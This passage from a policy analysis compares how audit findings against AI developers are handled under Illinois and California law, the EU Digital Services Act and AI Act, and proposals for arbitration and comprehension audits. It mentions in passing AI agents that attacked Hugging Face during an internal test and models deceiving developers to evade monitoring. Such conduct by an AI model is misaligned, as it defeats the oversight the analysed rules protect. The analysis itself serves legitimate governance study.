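The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule excludes a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models.

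The auditor is entitled to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on company premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality. METR worked under similar limits after the Hugging Face attack.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations, explain each one and its rationale, and include any recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough power. The report lists the audit staff, any conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

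Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but not redactions made merely because a finding is embarrassing. As far as those protections allow, the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

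The developer must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means the audited model, a developer that withdraws that model in June 2030 could destroy the report in June 2035. If it means any of the developer's advanced models, the 5 years might not start until the developer has withdrawn them all. The Act does not require the auditor to keep a copy, and the developer may forbid it from keeping one, so a developer that disputes a finding may hold the only complete record of it.

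### A refused finding, from draft to attorney general

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review a new model's test results before the model is used "extensively" internally. In 2028 an auditor finds that 900 engineers used a new model for 19 days before the committee met. The developer replies that this was a trial, so the promise didn't apply yet.

The auditor sends a draft report on 2 October. The Act has no rules on drafts, so the company has no guaranteed chance to correct errors and no deadline for comments. The company could argue about the word "extensively" for months, because the 30 days for publication start only when it receives the final report.

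The company could also look for a more agreeable auditor. The Act doesn't prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor mid-audit or require it to tell anyone, so the replacement might never learn of the first auditor's draft. A listed company that parts with its financial auditor has to disclose their disagreements, but this developer would only have to make sure somebody completed an audit.

In this case the company keeps its auditor, who stands by the finding and delivers the final report on 1 November. Because the auditor must explain the deviation and its rationale, the report will probably mention, in the auditor's own words, that the company considered the 19 days a trial. The Act doesn't require the company to write a reply, have an executive sign one, or show the report to its board. If the auditor had considered the lapse immaterial, the report could have omitted it.

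An auditor who wanted a signed reply from the company could cite the Act's reference to best practices, since auditors in other fields already record both sides' positions. The company could answer that the Act lists the report's contents and that a management response isn't among them.

The company publishes on 1 December. It writes the summary itself and mentions "one difference of interpretation". It blacks out the numbers 900 and 19 in the report, explaining that they would reveal how it organises its research. Readers can see that the two sides disagree about whether the use was extensive, but not how many people used the model or for how long.

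The Act doesn't appoint anyone to check these redactions before publication. The next auditor could object to them about a year later, because it can read the unredacted report and must assess whether the developer followed the redaction rules. If the developer had left the finding out of its summary entirely, the attorney general could argue that the omission was a misleading statement about its compliance.

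The attorney general can see the report on request, but only the same copy "with redactions". The office could sue the company for failing to follow its own framework, but it would have to decide whether to sue before seeing the two numbers, which it would probably obtain through pretrial discovery.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. An adverse audit report doesn't lead to a penalty by itself, and the Act doesn't let the state respond to one by ordering a correction or stopping the company from using the model.

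If the attorney general does nothing, the finding stays open. The office doesn't have to explain its decision, and the next auditor doesn't have to follow up on the finding. Starting in 2029, the emergency management agency will report on safety incidents every year. It may include other information it considers relevant, but it doesn't have to list unresolved audit findings.

### Who may speak to the state

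The auditor has no duty to report its finding to the attorney general, and the Act doesn't expressly give it the right to do so. A confidentiality clause might forbid it. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and an auditor could presumably do the same. Such incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not a committee meeting held 19 days late.

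The developer's own safety staff have stronger rights than the auditor. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, the emergency management agency or a federal authority about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can also complain anonymously inside the company, which must then update them monthly and show the complaints and its responses to its directors and officers at least once a quarter. Directors and officers accused in a complaint are excluded from this review. An engineer who agreed with the auditor about the 19 days would therefore have a more certain way to reach the board than the auditor would.

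According to LegiScan, the law also changes the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who disclose violations in good faith. The Whistleblower Act protects employees against their employers. An audit firm that lost next year's contract because of a finding would have no obvious remedy under either law.

### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws are mainly about who may call themselves a competent AI auditor.

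SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors that the state recognises as experts in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The same text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria.

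Under one of those criteria, which could affect disputes, the agency must consider whether an organisation is free from the developer's control when it reaches conclusions and makes recommendations, including whether its contracts protect that freedom. The agency could decide that an evaluator doesn't meet this criterion if a developer can block publication of its conclusions, as OpenAI could with parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the law restricts control over "reaching" conclusions and doesn't mention publishing them, so a developer could argue that a right to block publication is a separate matter.

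SB 813 requires recognised organisations to report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on their findings. It doesn't require developers to respond to those findings. It gives the organisations no special right to report a refusal and no protection if a developer retaliates. The agency must create procedures for suspending organisations, for example over conflicts of interest or material misrepresentations in audit reports.

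SB 813 may also affect lawsuits over harm from AI systems. The fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. A developer would naturally mention the audit in its defence. The injured person would then want to know whether the audit had left any findings open, but SB 813 has no rule making the report public.

### California's registry

AB 1405 will be harder to avoid. From 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. That would probably include checking whether a company follows its legally required safety framework, but it might not include testing how well a model can write computer viruses.

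The auditor must give the developer a report with its results and the evidence for them. Where appropriate, the report also describes measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that wasn't assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. If a developer withheld 70% of the relevant transcripts, the auditor would have to record that, but the law doesn't require it to tell anyone other than the developer.

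The auditor must keep the report and the documents that support its results for at least ten years. This is an advantage over Illinois's law, because the developer can't end up with the only copy. The requirement may also cause contract disputes, since an auditor that isn't allowed to take documents off the developer's premises will struggle to keep the evidence for its findings.

AB 1405 has no procedure for disputed findings. The developer doesn't have to reply in writing, and neither side has to tell the state about a refusal. A developer can change auditors without giving a reason, and the departing auditor has no right to respond. Earlier versions of the bill would have limited auditors' disclosure of confidential information, with some exceptions. The final law leaves this to contracts and other laws, so an auditor that wants to warn the attorney general has to check its contract first.

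Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct on a state website. A state agency may investigate, and if it finds a violation, it may remove the auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency gives it written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board. The state keeps misconduct reports for as long as the auditor remains registered, plus ten years.

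An executive who disliked a finding could therefore complain to the state about the auditor's competence, but the auditor would have no equivalent form for reporting that a company had refused a finding. The executive would still have to show a violation of the law, so disliking a finding shouldn't be enough to put the auditor's registration at risk.

AB 1405 also protects the auditor's own employees from retaliation. Suppose a junior auditor finds a serious fault, and a partner deletes the finding to keep the client happy. The law requires independent and impartial judgement, so the junior auditor could report the partner's decision to the attorney general, and the firm could not retaliate. The protection doesn't cover retaliation by the developer against the firm.

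Lawmakers also weakened a limit on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to drop a disputed finding. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill described amendments to restrict this "revolving door". Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply the day after it ends.

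### New York and the federal bill

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit requirement among the features that Illinois added to the template its law shares with New York's and with California's earlier transparency law. DLA Piper likewise describes the three laws as similar, with the audit provisions as the prominent exception.

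New York does not require an audit, so it has no procedure for handling an auditor's findings. When a developer hires an evaluator voluntarily, the evaluator has to rely on its contract for a written response to its findings, permission to approach the state, and any protection against losing the work.

The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill, so it doesn't currently require developers to answer findings or give auditors any rights. If Congress passed it, its wording on audits would determine whether it could replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal rules on incidents, catastrophic risk and independent audits are substantially equivalent or, for incident reports and audits, stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency must designate which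 federal rules qualify, in consultation with the attorney general.

Illinois doesn't require a written reply when a developer and its auditor disagree, so a federal audit law could be equivalent to Illinois's without requiring one.

### How much of a finding should be secret

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an audit confidential, because the details can help attackers and competitors. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 after Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and others raised concerns. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the changes clarified what the audit should include, who could perform it and how to protect proprietary information.

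Business groups also doubt the quality of the audits. Citizen Portal reported that a California Chamber of Commerce representative testified against AB 1405, calling it premature because the field lacks objective standards. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and distrust. If she is right, publishing a contested finding could harm a developer that did nothing wrong. That risk is a good argument for printing a written reply next to the finding, so the developer can explain why it thinks the auditor made a mistake.

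Supporters of publication compare AI audits with financial ones. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which backed AB 1405, told the same hearing that businesses would not work without audited financial statements. Investors can read those statements, but AB 1405 doesn't give the public a right to read an AI auditor's report. According to the Daily Herald, Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said that governments had built safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel so that people could trust them. A redacted finding seems unlikely to earn that trust when the company that disputes it chose the redactions.

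California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have exempted audit reports from public records requests but given the attorney general unredacted copies on request, according to the California Legislature. Illinois adopted a similar exemption, which covers any unredacted audit reports the state holds, but didn't require developers to hand those reports over.

Developers could object that they might share less with an auditor if every document they showed it could end up with the attorney general, the official who would sue them. The risk is real, but the auditor already has a legal right to the materials it needs. Illinois officials also already receive confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, and the state tells them to limit access to staff who need the information. If the full report had the same protection, the attorney general could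 read the two missing numbers before deciding whether to sue.

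## European rules on refused audit recommendations and outside evaluations

The European Union already requires some companies to answer their auditors in writing, which Illinois and California do not. The requirement comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law whose strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those rules have covered ChatGPT since August 2026. The EU's AI Act, which covers the models themselves, lets the European Commission run its own tests on a disputed model but does not require developers to answer auditors in writing.

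### How a platform refuses a recommendation

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each of these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out three grades, which the auditor applies to each legal obligation. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the company's own benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion with enough confidence must explain why.

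If a grade is lower than positive, the auditor adds "operational recommendations" and a timeframe for carrying them out. The company may not interfere with the report. The two sides must include a procedure for resolving disputes about the audit in their contract, and they attach the contract to the report.

The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report with the measures it will take. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance, according to the text of Article 37(6) in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Companies enter the reasons and the alternatives in separate fields on a form, and neither field includes a prompt for the name of the manager who decided.

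Under Article 42, the company must send both reports without undue delay to the Commission and to the regulator in its home country. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but the regulators receive the full text and the reasons for each removal. In Illinois, by contrast, the attorney general receives the redacted copy. Article 42 doesn't specify how long the reports must stay online.

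The next year's auditor must check whether the company met its audit duties in the previous year, including the duty to justify refusing a recommendation. The auditor could therefore object if the company gave no reason, but the rules are less clear about whether the auditor could object to a bad reason.

### X and its first auditor

X's *Independent Audit* (2024), which FTI Consulting completed on 27 August 2024, covers the social media platform's first year under these rules. X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024).

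FTI had not seen enough evidence that X enforced its terms of service objectively. X gave privileges to accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks, and FTI thought X's existing processes made uneven enforcement unavoidable. FTI recommended consistent processes for all accounts. X refused, and wrote "Not applicable" in the field for alternative measures. It argued that context matters, and that moderators need to deal with posts from popular accounts first because those posts can spread further. It added that paying subscribers were subject to the same rules and that it had suspended many of them.

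In its reply, X explains why moderators might look at a popular account sooner, but not whether they judge it by the same standard. Readers can see this gap because the form puts FTI's finding directly above X's answer. X may have been entitled to leave out an alternative measure, because FTI had graded the obligation "positive with comments" and so had not identified any non-compliance for such a measure to address.

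X also rejected a recommendation about notifying users. FTI found that X didn't tell users when it changed its Rules and Policies, even though these were part of its user agreement. X replied that it did announce significant changes to the users they specifically affected.

A third refusal concerned FTI's suggestion that X add an email address to its contact page. X decided that this would slow its handling of cases and said it was considering a new contact form instead. It wrote this under "measures taken" and entered "Not applicable" in the field for refusals, so a researcher who searched only the refusal fields would miss it.

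The most serious disagreement was about Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI was the only one of the first auditors to give negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but never produced the document.

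X refused to carry out these recommendations too. It pointed out that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, that what those duties meant was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The last reason has some merit, since a company could rebuild its risk assessment for an auditor and then have to rebuild it again for the regulator. But X would have had to produce the missing document under almost any reading of the law, and Albert considered the argument a weak excuse for disregarding FTI's findings altogether.

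X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating, in line with guidance from a group of large accounting firms to which it belongs. BDO's audit, published by X (2025), also gives no opinion or assurance on X's implementation report. X (2025) based its next implementation report, in September 2025, on BDO's audit, so FTI's findings dropped out of the yearly cycle even though no one had closed them. Unlike Super Micro, X did not have to disclose why it changed auditors or ask FTI for a public letter.

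The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. But it had still not decided whether X had broken the risk duties, two years after opening its investigation and more than a year after X refused FTI's advice.

### Google and Wikimedia

Google disputed the overall grades in its 2025 audit. The accounting firm EY checked 352 obligations across five Google services, including YouTube and Google Search, and found that Google had complied with 331. The other 21 were spread across all five services, so each received a negative overall opinion. In its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), Google objected that this "binary standard" hid how well each service had complied.

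Google's objection had some merit. EY gave Google Shopping a negative conclusion partly because one policy lacked a summary, and someone who saw only the overall opinions couldn't distinguish this from X's failure to assess its risks properly. But the Commission's rules determine the overall grade, so Google's disagreement was really with the Commission, not EY.

Google reported that it had already fixed 18 of the 21 problems. EY had assessed 11 of these fixes during the audit, including nine for problems from the year before. Google made the other seven after the audit period ended, so they were unverified when it published them.

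YouTube must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have approved to report illegal content. EY sampled ten of their reports and found that YouTube had not handled three promptly. YouTube had improved its procedure in March 2025, before the audit period ended, but Google acknowledged that EY had not tested the new procedure.

YouTube postponed its decision on another recommendation. EY wanted desktop users without a YouTube channel to be able to report illegal content on the page where they found it. YouTube replied that these users could use a web form, and that it would decide how far a change was "necessary and appropriate" within EY's timeframe, which ran to the end of February 2026. The implementation report therefore doesn't show whether YouTube refused. Companies can delay a refusal in this way until long after they publish the report that is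 supposed to explain it.

Holistic AI, the auditor of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, recommended separate terms of use for the EU that didn't refer to laws from elsewhere. The foundation answered that it would make its existing terms "less US-centric". The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, saw this as a rebuff. Wikimedia had offered an alternative, but it hadn't plainly rejected the recommendation or explained why it preferred a single set of terms.

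Keeping the same auditor seems to help with follow-up. EY could check nine repairs from its own first audit. Its 2025 report also contains a recommendation about documenting risk scores that EY probably carried over from the previous year, since its timeframe began in September 2024. Albert noted that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors among the first 19 services to publish two rounds of reports.

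### Disagreements that never arise

A company has to justify a refusal only if its auditor has made a recommendation, and auditors often avoid the most contentious subjects. In its first audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating. KPMG did the same for six provisions in its audit of TikTok. The auditors' industry group argued that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditors hadn't seen.

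Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no legal basis for these gaps. Auditors may withhold a conclusion if they lack evidence, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. If auditors could decline to judge an issue because a regulator might know more, they could do so for almost anything under investigation. FTI, by contrast, reached conclusions in its audit of X while the Commission was still investigating.

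Auditors can also avoid disagreement by letting the company define the standard. EY and Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to act on user complaints "without undue delay", which Facebook defined as 72 hours. EY could check whether Facebook met this deadline, but it didn't question whether 72 hours was short enough. Holznagel could point this out because the contract was attached to the audit report, but AI evaluators' contracts are rarely public in full.

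An AI developer audited against its own framework, as in Illinois, could do the same. If it defined a "prompt" review of a dangerous incident as one within 30 days, its auditor would have no reason to object to a review on day 29.

### Have published reasons changed anything?

The audits have led to corrections. X fixed the faulty route to its contact forms within weeks, and EY confirmed that Google had fixed nine problems from its first audit. But both companies had accepted the recommendations, so these fixes are little evidence of what happens after a company refuses one.

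X is the clearest test so far, and publication does not appear to have changed its position on systemic risk. It gave its reasons, attracted criticism and hired an auditor that gave no conclusion. Albert concluded that the audits were adding "not very much" to the enforcement of these duties. But X is only one company, observed over two years, and it was already in an unusually bitter dispute with the Commission. Other companies may have accepted recommendations because they didn't want to defend a refusal in public, but this wouldn't show in their reports.

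Researchers could get a better answer by checking the later reports for every recommendation that platforms refused in 2024. They would have to read the audits closely, because a new auditor may drop an old finding or describe it differently.

Fines may influence companies more than the duty to publish reasons does, though the evidence for that is also indirect. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had imposed €870 million in DSA fines, including €550 million on AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. AliExpress's first auditor had withheld its conclusions on systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company whether or not an auditor has found fault with it. In the recitals to its audit rules, the Commission described audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators.

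### ChatGPT comes under the audit rules

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these audits on 31 August 2026, when the Commission classified it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

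The first audit covers a period that begins four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The auditor has up to a year from then to finish its report, so it could arrive as late as the beginning of 2028. OpenAI would then have a month to respond to any recommendations, and would have to publish the report and its response within three months of receiving the report.

The audit will cover only part of what OpenAI does. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and they expect many questions about the decision's effects to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. The risks that OpenAI must assess include illegal content, harm to minors, and threats to elections and public security. If an auditor found that OpenAI had underestimated how often ChatGPT's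 search answers encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, OpenAI would have to accept the auditor's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing it. METR's findings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably fall outside the audit, because those agents were part of an internal test.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which includes large-scale accidents and loss of control over AI. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

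That expectation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

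Under the Safety and Security chapter, independent outside evaluators should test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company may skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed properly. It may also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

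The company describes all this in a Model Report. By the time the model goes on sale, the company normally gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, and it may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it.

This does not guarantee that the AI Office will read an evaluator's original text. The company must include the reports only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, and evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. The chapter also doesn't stop a company from negotiating changes before the evaluator finishes its report. Under terms like those METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, a developer could block a conclusion in the public report and then give the AI Office that same report, complete and unredacted. The AI Office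 would have to ask for earlier drafts to find out what was missing.

The company must explain in the Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether and how outside evaluators' input informed this. If it used no outside evaluator, it must justify the exception. It doesn't have to answer findings one by one, so it could write that it had considered the evaluation as a whole and still found the risk acceptable.

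OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, before AISI could verify its repaired safeguards. If AISI counted as one of OpenAI's outside evaluators under the Code, OpenAI had to tell the AI Office how AISI's work had informed the release decision. It didn't have to explain separately why it released the model without that verification. Either way, the public can't read the Model Report.

METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey fit the Code less well. The chapter's rule on outside evaluators covers tests of a model, but METR was reviewing the reasoning in a company's risk report. Anthropic could probably satisfy the rule with outside tests, without asking anyone to check that reasoning.

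Companies must keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can ask for them during that time. A company publishes a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. A disputed finding could therefore stay on file for a decade without appearing in any public document.

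Under the chapter, companies promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing a model after its release or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as disclosing security weaknesses responsibly. A company that left the European Code would no longer be bound by this promise. Illinois gives its auditors no comparable protection.

### Alerts and the Commission's own tests

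An evaluator that can't persuade a developer has an indirect way to involve the Commission. The AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

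An evaluator can't issue an alert, but it could report its findings to the panel if its contract allowed. The panel would have to decide that the risk was serious enough to justify an alert, and the Commission could still decline to act. A disagreement about whether a safety report was well argued would probably not justify one unless it pointed to a specific danger.

The evaluator's staff may also be able to contact the AI Office. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect self-employed people and contractors' employees as well as a company's own workers, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove that protection. An evaluator who reported a genuine breach through the proper channels would probably be better protected than an auditor in Illinois. But a developer can reject a finding without breaking the law, and the rules might not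 protect someone who reported only the rejection.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on these models. It would normally begin by asking the developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests.

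If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

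These powers suit disputes that a test can settle. If another evaluator found a jailbreak and couldn't check the repair, the Commission's experts could try the same jailbreak on the version that customers use. Testing would be less decisive if the two sides disagreed about how much danger is acceptable. The Commission could still impose its own judgement, but would need to defend that judgement against a company that knows the model better.

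### Which law settles a disagreement

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Compulsory audit every year | Expected by the Code, with exceptions |
| Reasons for refusing a recommendation | Required in writing within a month | Not required for each finding |
| Full report goes to | The Commission and a national regulator | The AI Office |
| Public can read | The audit and the company's reply, without confidential parts | At most, a summary by the company |
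| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual revenue | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the DSA requires a company to explain in writing why it refused a recommendation. Both laws allow the Commission to decide the underlying dispute but don't require it to. An auditor can't demand a ruling, and the Commission has no deadline for giving one.

Under the DSA, the Commission can investigate a company and declare that it has broken the law, and it must publish that decision. If the breach concerns systemic risk, the company must also draw up a plan to correct it, including another independent audit to check the work. A recommendation that the company had refused could become part of this binding plan. But the Commission decides whether the company met its legal duties, and might never rule on a particular sentence in the auditor's report.

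The AI Act is better suited to a technical dispute about a model, because the Commission can run the disputed test again. But the public may never learn the result, because Articles 90 to 93 don't require the Commission to publish an alert from the panel or the findings of its own evaluation.

The Commission will be able to apply both laws to ChatGPT. If OpenAI refused an auditor's recommendation about the search function, the AI Office could read the company's published reasons and ask for evidence if they depended on a doubtful claim about the underlying model.

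## Proposals for appeals, arbitration and a lasting register

When a developer rejects an auditor's finding, European law lets the Commission settle the matter but doesn't require it to. Researchers have proposed other ways to reach a decision, mainly arbitration, appeal boards and repeat audits. They have written much less about where to keep a record of findings that remain disputed after these steps.

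### Arbitration

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence outsiders can place in the result. At level 1, a small team tests one AI system for a few weeks and takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, auditors spend months examining the company more widely and rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. At level 3, auditors work for several years and may examine anything. A level 4 audit would also detect skilful deception by the company, which seemed infeasible to the researchers in January 2026. They estimate very roughly that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more.

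A deeper audit leaves less room for disputes about facts. If a company insists that its monitoring software raised an alert, a level 3 auditor can check the log, while a level 1 auditor may have to take the company's word for it.

Whatever the level, Brundage and colleagues want the company to be able to respond at set points during the audit. It could correct factual errors in the draft findings, supply evidence or context the auditors had missed, and comment on preliminary conclusions before they became final. The auditors would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers could see what the company had objected to and how the auditors had dealt with it. The auditors would also have to limit the company's part so that it couldn't steer the outcome, and the conclusions would remain theirs.

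If the two sides still disagreed, they would turn to structured escalation such as arbitration, in which a neutral outsider decides. This must not significantly delay or obstruct the audit. The researchers leave open whether an arbitrator could order an auditor to change a finding. That power would deprive the auditor of the final say over its findings. Without it, the ruling would only be another opinion, although a board that had to choose between its managers and its auditor might find a neutral one very useful.

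If an audit ends before the arbitrator rules, the finding may have to be marked as disputed in the report. Someone then has to add the ruling months later, where readers of the original report will see it.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that independent mediators quickly settle disputes over how much auditors may see. They would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refused access without a good reason, though the company could contest that conclusion before an arbitrator. Arbitrators could also rule on disputed redactions. The quoted terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI do not name anyone to settle disputes over redactions.

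However, an arbitrator needs criteria for judging a finding, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors of advanced AI don't yet have detailed, generally accepted ones. An arbitrator could decide whether the monitoring software missed ten out of 38 attempts, but without such criteria it is much harder to decide whether ten misses make a "very low" risk rating unreasonable.

The same researchers want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need government approval. It would inspect auditors' work, for example by having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit, and could revoke their accreditation. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and audit industries.

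This body would mainly judge whether auditors did their work properly. It could also affect disputes over individual findings, because its inspectors could notice an auditor who gave way every time a client objected, but only if they had a record of the objections.

### Appeals against a comprehension audit

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a more complete appeal procedure for an unusual kind of audit, one that checks whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The leading developers report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, so employees may be approving work they have barely read. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers wrote about 36% as many comments per line of AI-assisted code in mid-2026 as in early 2024.

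The auditors choose and study a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain how the contribution works, why they designed it that way and what results they got. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, since the whole field understands that poorly. The auditors then award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

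After a failure, the company must pause all releases of systems that depend on the contribution, including internal releases, until it corrects the problem. Its staff therefore have a strong reason to contest a bad grade.

Auditors can issue their report in two stages. They first send a draft to the people who attended the meeting, who have a fixed period to request corrections. After answering the requests, the auditors send the final report to the same people, their managers, the company's leadership and anyone else responsible for governance, possibly including outside auditors or a regulator. The public may get a redacted copy.

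The team or its managers can then appeal to an audit review board. This could be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors or, in a company that audits itself, an internal oversight team. The board examines the notes or recording of the meeting and usually talks to both sides. It may send a second team to do a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues strongly prefer that it rely on the original meeting, because by a second meeting the staff could have learned what they didn't know at the first.

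If the auditors fail a team because nobody could explain how it had filtered the training data, and the team replies that an engineer did, the board can listen to the recording. Few of the AI disputes described so far had evidence that both sides could check so easily.

Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal, so a company can't delay them by appealing. But an auditor's mistake could hold up a release until the board rules, and the proposal sets no deadline for a ruling.

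Bodkin and colleagues propose giving each required correction a deadline and an owner. The owner is the responsible manager after a conditional pass and a senior executive after a failure. Restrictions end only when the auditors confirm the correction, so the company can't close a finding by announcing a fix. The company also can't simply accept the risk after a failed audit. The audit records go into tamper-proof storage for a minimum period, which the researchers don't specify.

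No AI company has tried any of this, and the researchers suggest starting with a pilot that would not restrict releases. Even in the full version, the company's own research leaders would enforce the restrictions, and the auditors would check that they did. The method also can't replace other audits, because Anthropic's staff could have passed by explaining every detail of the survey that METR criticised, and the survey would have been just as weak.

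### Findings that the company may choose from

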